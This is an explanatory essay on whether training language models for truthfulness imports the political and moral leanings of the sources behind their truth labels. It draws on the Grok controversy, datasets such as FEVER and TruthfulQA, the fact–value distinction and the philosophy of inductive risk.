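# Does training AI for truthfulness import the value leanings of trusted sources?

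## How models are taught what is true, and the argument that values come too

Truthfulness training aims to make a language model assert true things and avoid false ones. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers can't connect it to the facts directly, so they mostly train it to match conclusions already reached by encyclopedias, textbooks, fact-checkers, scientific bodies and news organisations. Critics argue that these institutions have political and moral leanings, and that a model picks up those leanings when it learns their conclusions. If the critics are right, developers may have to give up some accuracy to make a model politically even-handed, or some even-handedness to make it accurate.

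In June 2025, for example, a user of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok answered that right-wing violence had been "more frequent and deadly", cited Reuters and the US Government Accountability Office, and added that biased reporting might skew perceptions. Musk, who also owns X, called this "objectively false" and wrote that Grok was "parroting legacy media", according to Gizmodo's *Elon Says He's Working to 'Fix' Grok After AI Disagrees With Him* (2025). When another user asked whether Grok agreed with Musk, the chatbot listed 267 right-wing incidents with 91 deaths and 66 left-wing incidents with 19 deaths, citing a study in the journal PNAS and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

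The evidence supports Grok's first answer. CSIS's own dataset, which Axios described in *Study* (2025), lists 152 far-right attacks and 112 deaths since 2016, against 41 left-wing attacks and 13 deaths. Extremism researchers writing for PBS agreed that right-wing attacks account for most of the deaths, though they noted that definitions differ and that the Justice Department had recently removed a government-sponsored study of the subject. But in the first half of 2025, far-right attacks fell steeply and left-wing attacks outnumbered them for the first time in 30 years, so a question about which attacks were more frequent in those six months alone would have had the opposite answer.

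Accurate or not, some people read the answer as partisan, and the remedy was to change what the chatbot trusted. Musk vowed to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", according to *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (Michigan Public, 2025). By July, Grok had new instructions to assume that some media information is biased. Fortune (2025) reported that at least one user then accused Grok of calling the election of more Democrats "detrimental" and citing the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in support.

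### Truthfulness, honesty and calibration

Musk's complaint was about truthfulness: the property of asserting what is true and not what is false, whatever the speaker believes. Honesty is the property of asserting what one believes, with the confidence one has. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, wrote both as conditionals and added a third:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
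- Honest: if the system states S, then it believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

A system that is honest and has accurate beliefs is therefore truthful, but honesty alone does not ensure that what it says is true. A company spokesperson who sincerely repeats a claim that her colleagues know to be false is honest but untruthful. A dealer who sells a painting as a genuine Vermeer while believing it to be a forgery is dishonest, even if the painting turns out to be real and his claim is true by luck.

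Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness to honesty as the standard for AI, because nobody has settled what it means for a program to believe something. Also, if training rewards a system both for honesty and for some falsehood, the system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood, which they call strategic delusion. The drawback of truthfulness is that the checker has to compare the model's statements with the world, and so needs somebody's account of the world, whereas checking honesty requires looking inside the model.

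A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true. A calibrated model can still assert many falsehoods, since about one in five of those claims is wrong. A model that answers a thousand questions correctly but states only 60% confidence in each answer is truthful but badly calibrated.

None of these properties determines which truths a model tells, or whether it tells any. A model that replies "no comment" to everything is perfectly truthful, and so is one that recites only true facts that flatter one party. Evans and colleagues accept this. They want rules for a narrow sense of truthfulness that doesn't cover using true statements to mislead. They leave that to a broader, vaguer ideal.

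### From raw text to a trained model

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the developer has a model predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web. The resulting base model absorbs a great many facts, but the objective rewards likely text, whether or not it is true. For example, if people often write that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, that is a good prediction for the text that follows a question about what happens if you smash one.

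In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) called such errors imitative falsehoods and found that larger models of the time generally made more of them. The smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 gave a bland, true answer about the mirror, and the largest gave the superstition. The best model they tested answered 58% of their questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Current models do far better, largely because developers now give them further training after they learn to predict text.

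In the next stage, developers collect questions and answers, give each answer a truth label ("true" or "false"), and continue training so that the model favours the answers labelled true. Evans and colleagues also describe a cruder version, in which developers give more weight to textbooks, academic papers and legal texts in the training text, and less to whatever they consider unreliable.

Labels cover only the questions people thought to ask, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers. They train it on pairs of answers to the same question, one right and one wrong, so that it scores the right one higher. The usual formula for the probability that answer A is better than answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. A two-point lead gives a probability of about 88%, and training pushes the right answer's probability towards 100%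 for every labelled pair. The trained reward model can score any text, including text on subjects absent from the pairs.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the main model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the main model towards answers that score well. At this stage the main model learns from the labels only indirectly, through the reward model's scores. It is therefore trained to match whatever pattern the reward model found in the labels, intended or not.

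### Who supplied the labels

Commercial developers rarely publish their label sets, but three academic datasets from 2017 to 2021 are public. Although they are old by the standards of current models, they show where truth labels come from.

The oldest is SciQ, a set of 13,679 science exam questions described in *Crowdsourcing Multiple Choice Science Questions* (Welbl, Liu and Gardner, 2017). The researchers gathered 28 textbooks from free publishers such as CK-12 and OpenStax and used a filter to pick out promising paragraphs. A crowd worker saw three paragraphs, chose one and wrote a question that it answered. A second worker supplied three wrong answers, with help from a program that suggested plausible ones. The budget was $10,415, or about 76 cents a question. The researchers did not expect the workers to know any science, because the textbook was the authority.

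One SciQ item asks for the least dangerous kind of radioactive decay, and the answer marked correct, based on the source paragraph, is alpha decay. This is true when the source is outside the body, but alpha emitters are among the most harmful when inhaled or swallowed. A worker who had only the paragraph could not have known this. The filter also screened out sentences with modal verbs such as "may" and "might", so it favoured paragraphs that didn't hedge.

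Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) built the *FEVER* dataset from Wikipedia, whose rules tell editors to rely on published sources. Annotators took sentences from the introductions of about 50,000 popular pages, turned them into short claims, and altered the claims, for instance by negating them or swapping one person for another. Annotators who did not know the original sentence then labelled each of the 185,445 claims Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo.

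FEVER's annotators were instructed not to rely on their own knowledge when labelling claims. For the claim "Shakira is Canadian", they had a Wikipedia sentence describing her as a Colombian singer. Because a person can hold two citizenships, the dataset's makers advised the label NotEnoughInfo unless Wikipedia had something more explicit. A FEVER label therefore records what Wikipedia supports, and it serves as a truth label only when someone uses it that way.

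Lin and colleagues wrote the 817 questions of TruthfulQA themselves, to test whether models repeat popular misconceptions on subjects including health, law and politics. Each question comes with true and false reference answers and a supporting source, such as a Wikipedia page. They judged answers by literal truth, a standard they likened to that of scientific articles or Wikipedia, so a claim that holds only within a belief system such as astrology counts as false. The labels rest on their own judgement, backed by a citation. One outside checker disagreed with 7% of a sample of 100 questions. Another answered 250 questions, and Lin and colleagues marked 6% of those answers false, though they suspected that the outside checkers had made some of the mistakes. Most of the questions have little to do with politics, but one is about what cold weather tells us about global warming, and GPT-3's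 answer, that global warming is a hoax, counts as false. That label is correct, and the view it marks as false is much more common on one side of American politics than on the other.

### Why developers defer

No developer could replace these authorities with its own investigations. Thorne and colleagues advised annotators to spend no more than two or three minutes on a claim. At that pace, comparing every claim in their dataset with an encyclopedia would take roughly 6,000 to 9,000 hours. Finding out whether the encyclopedia is right would take far longer.

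Answering the question put to Grok from scratch would mean collecting records of every politically motivated attack since 2016, deciding what counts as one, and assigning a motive to each attacker. CSIS researchers did this for 750 attacks and plots since 1994, sorting them into right, left, jihadist, ethnonationalist and other. A developer who checks an answer against their data adopts their sorting. The sorting matters. Grok's figures and CSIS's both have about four right-wing incidents for every left-wing one, but the ratio of deaths is about five to one in Grok's figures and nearly nine to one in CSIS's.

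This is deference, which means accepting a claim because a source asserts it, without assessing the evidence oneself. People do this too, and it usually serves them well. It goes wrong when a source changes its verdict for reasons that the person deferring cannot judge. Until November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stated on its website that studies had shown no link between vaccines and autism. The text then changed to "studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism". In CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*, doctors and public health advocates said the agency could no longer be trusted. In a statement carried by CBS News, the health department's spokesman defended the new wording as part of a commitment to "gold standard science".

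A developer with the CDC on its list of trusted sources then had to follow the reversal or overrule it. To overrule it, the developer has to assess the evidence itself, which deference was supposed to make unnecessary, or defer to other bodies that have assessed it. Both following and overruling the CDC will look political to somebody. Polling in KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty on Vaccines* found that Republican parents were more likely than others to be unsure about the autism claim or to lean towards believing it. The accurate answer is therefore closer to the views of one party's voters, even if the model has no political leaning.

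### Who would judge, and who might capture the judges

Evans and colleagues expected truthful AI to need judges. They considered small panels of experts, decentralised crowds such as Wikipedia's editors or the traders in a prediction market (where people bet on outcomes), and AI systems, alone or working with people. On questions where informed people reasonably disagree, such as the effect of minimum wages on unemployment, they suggested that the judges need not decide who is right. The judges could penalise the flat claim that a high minimum wage does not reduce employment, but allow a version that acknowledges the dispute.

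They worried most about capture. A central institution that sets the standard for true speech, they wrote, recalls the Ministry of Truth in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In a politicised field, some people would try to appoint sympathetic judges. Slanted early rulings could then persist, because later judges might treat them as precedent or because the institution might appoint AI systems it had certified as truthful to be judges. To guard against this, they proposed letting AI systems voice almost any opinion with a suitable caveat, and basing rulings on outside evidence instead of precedent. They also favoured having several judging bodies, but conceded that this would increase the chance of somebody capturing at least one.

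They hoped that at a later stage, when AI systems help to judge one another, a group of independently built judges would cancel out each one's individual biases. Errors common to all the judges would remain, and the worry about imported values concerns these shared errors. A set of honest institutions whose staff have similar priorities would be enough to produce them, without any conspiracy or captured ministry.

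### The argument in four premises

A rough version of the argument is already part of politics. The tech investor David Sacks called Wikipedia "hopelessly biased" and complained that it is now "a trusted source for AI model training", in a post to which Musk replied by announcing a rival encyclopedia, as The New York Sun recounted in *Elon Musk Announces AI-Powered ‘Grokipedia’ To Challenge Left-Leaning Wikipedia*. In full it has four premises:

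- P1. Models learn what is true from labels that trace back to trusted institutions.
- P2. Those institutions have a value leaning, meaning a systematic tilt towards one side's moral or political priorities.
- P3. The leaning affects what they publish as fact, and not only their opinions.
- P4. Training transmits the leaning to the model, even on topics that the labels never covered.
- Conclusion: truthfulness training imports the leaning.

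The argument applies whichever way the institutions lean. If xAI had trained Grok on labels from the Heritage Foundation, the same four premises would predict a tilt to the right.

Denying P1 means claiming that models learn what is true from something other than trusted sources. In mathematics and programming they often do, because a proof checker or a test run can label an answer right or wrong without relying on any institution's opinion. The claim is much harder to defend for questions about political violence or vaccine safety.

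Someone who denies P2 can accept that every institution has biases but must hold that those biases point in different directions. A developer could then draw on many sources and expect their biases to cancel out, much as Evans and colleagues hoped would happen with their group of AI judges.

The argument depends most on P3. A reader can accept that most of a newspaper's reporters vote the same way and still trust its casualty figures, because rival papers and the threat of a public correction constrain the figures more than the opinion columns. On this view, Grok's answer was accurate, and readers who found it partisan were objecting to the facts. But even if the figures are accurate, P3 would hold if political leanings shaped which figures anyone compiles, what they count as "violence", or how much proof the institution demands before it prints a claim.

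Anyone who denies P4 holds that training stays narrow, so that a model trained on biology questions learns biology, or at most a general habit of accuracy, and doesn't change how it treats taxation. Reward models make this less certain, because they score every subject using patterns learned from a few. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) found that reward models trained on truthfulness datasets usually preferred left-leaning statements. But if the labels have no slant, a tilt that appears after training on them did not come from the institutions behind them. It might come from pretraining, if the base model had already learned to associate careful factual prose with the politics of the people who tend to write it.

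## Factual claims, value judgements and statements that mix them

According to P3, an institution's leaning affects not only its opinions but also what it publishes as fact. Testing this requires a way to tell facts from opinions. A factual claim, such as "the UK minimum wage for adults is £12.71 an hour", describes how things are, and evidence can in principle settle it. An evaluative claim, such as "the minimum wage is too low", judges something good or bad, or tells somebody what to do.

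Hume gave the classic statement of the difference between factual claims and value judgements in *An Observation which may be found of some importance*, a paragraph of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He complained that writers on morality begin with claims about God or human affairs, joined by "is" and "is not", and then switch without notice to "ought" and "ought not". An "ought" expresses a new relation, he wrote, so the writer must give a reason for it. He found it "altogether inconceivable" that anyone could deduce an "ought" from claims of an entirely different kind.

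Hume's Law is the principle that no argument with purely factual premises validly leads to an evaluative conclusion, except in trivial cases. Suppose raising the minimum wage would increase the pay of two million people without eliminating any jobs. It still doesn't follow that the government should raise the minimum wage. That conclusion also requires the value judgement that the extra pay is worth the higher prices or lower profits that fund it, which many people would accept but wouldn't have learned from payroll data.

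### Words that describe and judge at once

Hume's rule is easy to apply when the value sits in a word like "ought" or "good". Philosophers call such words thin, because they judge a thing while barely describing it. Other terms are purely descriptive, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives "square", "gold" and "unequal in income" as examples. Thick concepts, such as "cruel", "selfish", "rude" and "courageous", seem to both describe and judge. The British philosopher Bernard Williams, who gave them that name in 1985, described them as both world-guided and action-guiding (quoted in Millgram 1995, *Thick Ethical Concepts and the Fact-Value Distinction*). "Selfish" is world-guided because people can apply it wrongly, for example to someone who has just given everything away. It is action-guiding because calling an act selfish usually gives somebody a reason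 not to do it.

Philippa Foot used such words against Hume's Law in 1958. She argued that if an act causes offence by showing a lack of respect, then it is rude, and to call it rude is to criticise it, so a description has led to an evaluation. The usual reply applies the same argument to a word that expresses values many people reject. By the same reasoning, an overt sexual display is lewd, and what is lewd is bad, so an overt sexual display is bad. But many people accept that something is an overt sexual display without thinking it bad.

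Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, argued that language doesn't divide into factual words and evaluative ones. His main example was "cruel". A parent who is told that a child's teacher is very cruel doesn't also need to be told that he is a bad man. But a historian can write that a king was exceptionally cruel, or that his cruelties provoked rebellions, and mean this as plain description. Putnam also argued that when researchers judge which theory is simpler, more coherent or more plausible, they are making judgements about how one ought to reason.

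That second point gives P3 little support, since preferring simple theories doesn't favour a political party. Putnam also didn't think that all claims are mixed. *The Last Collapse* (2022), an essay review of the book, describes his target as an inflated dichotomy rather than a distinction. Many claims can be clearly factual and many others clearly evaluative, even if some are neither.

### Can the description be separated from the judgement?

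One way to defend the dichotomy is to treat a thick word as a description with a verdict attached. R. M. Hare, an Oxford moral philosopher, pointed out that speakers can cancel the verdict by calling an act courageous in a flat tone, or in quotation marks, and adding that they don't mean to praise it. Millgram marks the cancelled version with a star, so "courageous\*" has the same description without the approval. If every thick word had a starred version, a fact-checker could check the description and leave the verdict to the reader.

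It is hard to say what the starred word applies to. Hare seemed to suggest that the descriptive part of "cruel" is "causing to suffer deeply". Putnam replied that before anaesthetics every operation caused great pain, yet the surgeons were not normally cruel. Conversely, somebody who deliberately leads a gifted young person into dissipation, wasting their talent, may be extremely cruel even if the victim never feels obvious pain. To sort these cases, we have to ask what the suffering was for and what matters in a life, which are already questions of value.

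John McDowell generalized the argument, concluding that the description and the value judgement in a thick word can't be separated. If they could, an outsider could learn the description alone and predict every new case in which insiders would use the word. But someone who can't imagine what people have against sexual display won't be able to predict what they will call lewd.

Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From thick to thin*, accept that the outsider would fail but deny that this makes the descriptive and evaluative parts inseparable. On their analysis, "x is distributively just" means roughly that x is good and has some unspecified features as a distribution that make any distribution with them good. The descriptive part still rules out generously helping a stranger, which may be admirable but isn't a distribution. Whether the features that matter are equality or reward for merit depends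 on one's values, so an outsider who knows only the descriptive part can't predict how people will use the word. Even so, the analysis uses only the word "good" and ordinary description.

This seems a good answer to McDowell, but it doesn't help the fact-checker much. Putnam, McDowell, Elstein and Hurka agree that values help determine which things a thick word applies to. If they are right, anyone who labels "the new tax is just" as true has taken a side, whether or not a philosopher could separate the word's descriptive and evaluative parts.

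Other philosophers hold that speakers convey an evaluation when they use a thick word, but that the evaluation isn't part of the word's meaning. Part of their evidence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, is that people who see nothing good about chastity avoid saying that Isolde is chaste, but are also reluctant to say that she isn't or to ask whether she is. This makes truth labels awkward, because an annotator who objects to the word appears to accept it by marking the sentence either "true" or "false". The better option is to rewrite the claim, for instance as a statement about whom Isolde has slept with.

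### Four ways a value can accompany a true claim

Rewriting thick words would not remove every value judgement that accompanies a factual claim. Such a judgement can come through the claim's wording, the selection of facts around it, the standard of proof applied to it, or a recommendation presented as a finding.

The best evidence on wording comes from Wikipedia. In *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language* (2013), Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky collected edits that editors had made to remove bias from disputed articles, and sorted a sample of 100. Of these, 57% corrected framing bias, meaning words that take a side, such as "liberated" instead of "captured" for the Israeli army's entry into eastern Jerusalem, or "pro-life" instead of "anti-abortion". The other 43% corrected epistemological bias, in which a word implies that something is true or doubtful.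 For example, writing that a critic "claimed" rather than "stated" something hints that the critic is wrong, and writing "murdered" rather than "killed" implies that the killing was unlawful and planned.

A reader can detect a value judgement in a word by replacing it with one that the other side would accept and checking what changes. Replacing "liberated" with "captured" removes the approval but keeps the claim that the army holds the city. Replacing "murdered" with "killed" also removes a factual claim, and if a court has convicted the killer of murder, the original word was accurate. The Low Pay Commission's *LPC summary of evidence 2025* (2025) contains a milder case, describing the effect of a minimum-wage rise on overall pay and prices as "minimal". A percentage would let readers decide for themselves whether the effect is small.

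The swap test has a weakness when the bias is epistemological. Verbs such as "reveal" and "realise" presuppose that what follows is true. Recasens and colleagues count such a verb as unbiased if reliable sources accept the claim, and as biased if only one side accepts it. An editor therefore has to decide which sources are reliable before checking the wording, and if those sources share a slant, wording with the same slant will pass as neutral. The biased word is also hard to find. In sentences that editors had corrected by changing one word, the researchers' program identified that word 34% of the time, and people did only slightly better.

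A report can mislead through its choice of facts, even if it uses no loaded words. In October 2026 the British government, on the advice of the independent Low Pay Commission, announced that the minimum wage for adults, officially the National Living Wage, would rise by 3.9% the following April, to £13.21 an hour. Young (2026), in *Healey raises minimum and living wages by 3.9 per cent*, reported that 2.3 million workers would get the rise and that, according to advisers, higher pay costs could slow hiring. A newspaper could print either fact without the other and still be accurate.

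The choice of comparison also matters. *It's good to be flexible* (Cominetti, 2026), an article for the Resolution Foundation, a British think tank, gave two estimates of the rise needed to keep the minimum wage at two-thirds of median pay. The commission's estimate in April was 3.7%, but newer pay data put the figure at 5.7%. A headline could truthfully call the 3.9% rise either bigger than the commission's April estimate or too small to keep up with typical pay.

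A researcher can test for selection by listing the true and relevant facts that each side would most want to see, then counting how many of each appear. One lopsided article proves little, because every article leaves out nearly everything, but a hundred that lean the same way are much better evidence. The same count can be run on a chatbot's answers.

The standard of proof is how much evidence an institution requires before it states something. Jobs for young people in Britain had been getting scarcer, and Cominetti wrote that nobody could say for sure whether minimum-wage rises were the cause. From the same research, one institution could truthfully write "there is no proof that the minimum wage costs young people jobs", and another "nobody has shown that the rise is safe for young workers". The two statements differ over who has to prove their case, which depends partly on which mistake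 would be worse. Philosophers call this problem inductive risk. Cominetti was open about his own choice, writing that because the damage might be real, it was "not worth taking the risk" of a larger rise for the young. The CDC's new wording on autism also shifts the burden of proof onto those who say that vaccines are not a cause.

Here the test is whether the institution treats equally well-supported claims the same way, whichever side they suit. If a think tank publicises a single study in which a higher minimum wage reduced staff turnover, it should be willing to publicise an equally good one in which employers responded by cutting hours.

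Recommendations are harmless when they are clearly labelled, as in the Low Pay Commission's *LPC advice to Government on 2026 minimum wage rates* (2025): "We recommend that the following rates apply". They cause problems when the sentence omits the goal. "To stay at two-thirds of median pay, the minimum wage would have to rise by 5.7%" is arithmetic. "The minimum wage needs to rise by 5.7%" looks like the same arithmetic, but a reader who doesn't care about the two-thirds target has no reason to accept it. Hume's test is to look for the premise that states the goal and, if it is missing, restore it with an "if" or a "to". If both sides can then accept a sentence they had disputed, the original was a recommendation.

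### A minimum-wage statement, split into claims

Official statements usually mix several of these. In the UK Government's *Low Pay Commission remit 2026* (2026), ministers told the commission what to consider when recommending the next year's rates. They wrote that they were proud of the minimum wage's impact since 1999, that "millions of workers have been lifted out of low hourly pay", and that the government had worked with businesses "to ensure wages are sustainable". The table splits this passage into atomic claims, which are small enough to judge one at a time.

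| Atomic claim | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The UK introduced its minimum wage in 1999. | Factual | Public records settle it. |
| The government is proud of the minimum wage's impact. | Mixed | It reports an attitude, and it also conveys that the impact was good. |
| Millions of workers have moved out of low hourly pay. | Factual | Pay data can settle it once somebody defines "low". |
| The minimum wage caused this. | Factual | It is a causal claim, and checking it requires an estimate of what pay would have been otherwise. |
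| The change was for the better ("lifted"). | Evaluative | Almost everybody agrees, but agreement doesn't make it a measurement. |
| The government worked with businesses. | Factual | Records of meetings could show it. |
| Wages are "sustainable". | Mixed | It combines a forecast of what employers can afford with a view of which job losses or price rises are acceptable. |

Four of the seven claims are factual, and a fact-checker could label them without taking a side. But an annotator who marks the whole passage "true" also endorses the other three. Labelling each claim separately would avoid that, though it wouldn't reveal what the ministers left out. None of the claims is about people whom employers might have hired at a lower wage, and an annotator who takes the claims one by one has no reason to notice the omission.

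The Low Pay Commission's own writing is drier but has some of the same problems. Its press release on the April 2026 rates, *LPC recommendations take the National Living Wage to £12.71*, consists mostly of figures, but it also promises that the increase "will ensure a real-terms pay rise for low-paid workers". That is a forecast stated as a certainty, since it depends on inflation. It is also about hourly pay, and a worker whose employer cuts her hours could take home less. A year earlier, *Letter from Baroness Stroud with LPC recommendations for 2025* described the commission's job as balancing several considerations so that the lowest-paid workers get "a fair wage". The next sentence is about GDP growth. A program that treats both sentences as findings from a trusted source will learn a view of fairness along with the growth figures.

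### Fair elections, harmful policies and poverty lines

"The election was fair" fits Elstein and Hurka's analysis of "just" quite well. The word "fair" restricts attention to features of the election, such as who could register, whether officials counted the ballots honestly, who drew the districts, and how much airtime each party had. Two observers can agree on all of this and still disagree about fairness, because one thinks equal rules and an honest count are enough and the other thinks the parties also need a roughly equal chance to be heard. Facts still limit the dispute. If a politician calls an election unfair because officials forged ballots, and they forged none, a fact-checker can label that reason false without having a theory of fairness.

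"The policy is harmful" mixes a factual claim with a value judgement, though it can sound purely factual, perhaps because "harmful" also appears in undisputed claims such as "arsenic is harmful". Most policies help some people and hurt others. Suppose a minimum-wage rise gives two million people more pay and leaves 20,000 without a job they would otherwise have had. It is close to a plain fact that the rise hurt those 20,000. Calling it harmful overall requires weighing each lost job against small gains for a hundred other people, and wage statistics don't show how much weight to give each. A source can make the claim checkable by naming the people and the loss, as in "the rise reduced employment among 18-to-20-year-olds".

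A claim about the poverty rate may contain no evaluative word and still depend on a value judgement, because someone has to define poverty. Suppose every household's income doubles after inflation. If the poverty line is 60% of the median income, the line doubles too, and the number of poor people stays the same. If the line is the cost of a fixed basket of necessities, poverty falls. The claim "poverty fell" is therefore true by one definition and false by the other. The choice of definition depends on whether one thinks poverty means going without necessities or falling far behind everybody else, and that is partly a view about what people owe one another. Once the line is set, the number of people below it is a factual matter.

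The two-thirds target for the minimum wage is a similar choice. The Low Pay Commission's *The National Minimum Wage in 2026* (2026) records that, under the government's instructions, two-thirds of median hourly earnings remains the "key reference point". According to Cominetti, the economist Arin Dube suggested at a Resolution Foundation event that 70% or more might be possible. Evidence can show what would happen to jobs at 70%, but deciding whether 70% is the right target also requires a value judgement about how much the extra pay is worth compared with any jobs lost.

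### What is left of P3 if every sentence is true

The strong form of P3 is that institutions' leanings lead them to publish falsehoods. This is false of any source that publishes only true sentences. A weaker form can still be true of such a source, namely that its leaning affects which true sentences it publishes, which words and definitions it uses, and how much proof it requires before publishing. Philosophers disagree about whether a recommendation such as "the government should raise the minimum wage" can be true. If it can't, a source that publishes only true sentences publishes no recommendations.

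Checking sentences one at a time can catch loaded words but not a slant in which facts a source chooses to publish. Suppose one institution publishes a thousand true sentences about the minimum wage, 900 of them about higher pay, and another publishes a thousand true sentences, 900 of them about lost jobs. A developer could take truth labels from either without importing any errors, but the two resulting models would have been trained on very different pictures of the same policy. P4 raises the question of whether they would then answer differently on the minimum wage, or on anything else.

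The weak form of P3 is easier to believe than the strong form but harder to prove. Every writer leaves facts out, so a critic has to show that the omissions mostly favour one side. The critic also has to show that the missing facts were as relevant and well supported as the ones included, because otherwise an institution would count as biased merely for leaving out bad evidence.

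## Standards of proof and whether calibration keeps values out

An institution can demand more proof from one side than from the other without publishing a false sentence. Some philosophers of science argue that values enter even when an institution has no side to favour, because deciding how much proof is enough requires judging how bad it would be to be wrong. If so, every verdict that a developer uses as a truth label depends partly on somebody's values. The model could instead output probabilities and leave the verdicts to its users, but whether this keeps values out depends on where the probabilities come from.

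### The argument from inductive risk

The philosopher Richard Rudner gave the classic version in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). His summary, which Jeffrey (1956) quotes in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, has four premises:

- Scientists, as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses.
- Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
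- How strong is strong enough depends on how serious a mistake would be.
- How serious a mistake would be is typically an ethical question.
- Conclusion: scientists, as scientists, make value judgements.

The second premise is hard to deny because there is always a gap between the evidence and the theory (Douglas 2009). An example supports the third. Suppose that tests on a sample make it equally probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus and that a batch of roller-skate ball bearings has no defects. A manufacturer could reasonably ship the bearings but hold back the vaccine, because a mistake about the vaccine could give children polio.

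Carl Hempel later named the chance of wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". The standard of proof that minimises the expected cost of such mistakes follows from a short calculation. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, C_FA the cost of wrongly accepting it and C_FR the cost of wrongly rejecting it. The expected cost of accepting is (1 − p) × C_FA, and the expected cost of rejecting is p × C_FR. Accepting is therefore the better choice when

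p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_FR)

In Jeffrey's example, a skater thinks the probability p that the ice on a lake will hold is 0.8. If a soaking is as bad as an afternoon's skating is good, the threshold for skating is 1/2 and the skater should go. If the water is so cold that a soaking is nine times as bad, the threshold rises to 9/10 and the skater should stay ashore, although the evidence about the ice is the same.

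Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extended the argument from the final verdict to the work that precedes it. Her main case is dioxin, a toxic pollutant. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats dosed with dioxin, and the study became central to regulation. Pathologists examined the same slides of female rats' livers at least three times: for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and for the paper industry in 1990. Their tumour counts differed. In 1990, the seven pathologists could not all agree, so they used majority votes.

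A pathologist who counts every borderline growth in a rat's liver as harmless makes dioxin look safer, and the public may get too little protection if that judgment is wrong. Counting them all as cancer may impose needless costs on industry. Hiding each rat's dose from the pathologists would not have removed the problem, because other liver damage revealed which rats had received high doses.

Scientists also had to choose how to interpret the results. Countries that assumed dioxin causes no cancer below a certain dose allowed about 100 times as much of it in the environment as countries, such as the US, that assumed no dose was safe.

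Douglas concludes that scientists should consider values wherever the evidence leaves them a choice. People take scientists' statements as authoritative, so mistakes have foreseeable effects on others, and scientists are as responsible for such effects as anybody else. But values may only help set the standard of proof and never count as evidence, so "I want X to be true, therefore X is true" remains a bad argument. Values also matter little when there is almost no doubt, or when an error would affect nobody outside the field.

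### Reporting probabilities instead of verdicts

Jeffrey agreed that accepting a hypothesis involves a value judgement, but denied that scientists should accept hypotheses at all. The hypothesis "This vaccine is free from active polio virus", for example, doesn't specify what the vaccine is for. A doctor deciding whether to inoculate a child needs a stricter standard than a vet deciding whether to inoculate a pet monkey, so no single verdict suits them both. Always using the strictest standard could lead the vet to reject a vaccine that is safe enough for the monkey. Jeffrey proposed that the scientist give both the same probability and let each apply their own threshold.

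He admitted this was a strange picture of science. Physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws, without adding how well confirmed they are. The picture also requires a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities, which he did not claim to have.

*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) argues that scientists don't need exact probabilities. They can report a range, list the outcomes they can't rule out, or write "if we accept this error rate, we find that...". Betz's model is the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives its authors. The guidance distinguishes six levels of understanding, from a poorly known process to a full probability distribution, and recommends a kind of statement for each. On dioxin, scientists could report the results under both interpretations, and elected officials could decide how much risk to take.

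A calibrated model looks like an ideal adviser of this kind. The doctor and the vet could ask it the same question, get the same 80% and reach different decisions. Unlike a textbook, a model can also attach a probability to any claim someone asks about. An institution's standard of proof would seem to become irrelevant, because it determines verdicts and the model doesn't issue any.

### Choices that come before the probability

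Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 80% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 80%, and must decide whether the evidence for that is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, though he counted Rudner's argument among the most serious objections to his view and conceded that the difficulties might be fatal.

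An ideal reasoner could have a degree of belief without deciding to accept it, but real people can be unsure what probability the evidence supports (Parker and Winsberg, *Values and evidence*, 2017). In *Acceptance, values, and probability* (2015), Steel argues that analysts therefore accept or reject the probabilities they calculate with, including their starting probabilities, so values can affect these choices too.

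Douglas made a similar point in her 2009 book: even a scientist who states the uncertainty must decide that this statement of uncertainty is accurate enough. Betz replied that scientists can keep weakening a statement until it is as secure as "Africa is larger than Australia". That seems right, but the weaker statement is also less useful. For example, "Raising the minimum wage may cost young people jobs" and "Raising the minimum wage may not cost young people jobs" are both very secure, but they don't give a minister enough information to set the wage.

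Other critics focus on how advisers communicate. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* argues against Betz that even the IPCC has to "translate" its claims. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, also argues from the form in which scientists must report their results. Jeffrey's position still has defenders, and *Individual values and inductive risk* renews the case for modelling scientific belief as probability.

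A language model is in one way closer to the ideal reasoner than a scientist is, because its probabilities come from training without a separate decision about whether to accept them. But people chose the training data, labels and measure of error, so they made the value judgements earlier, much as the pathologists did when they classified borderline growths.

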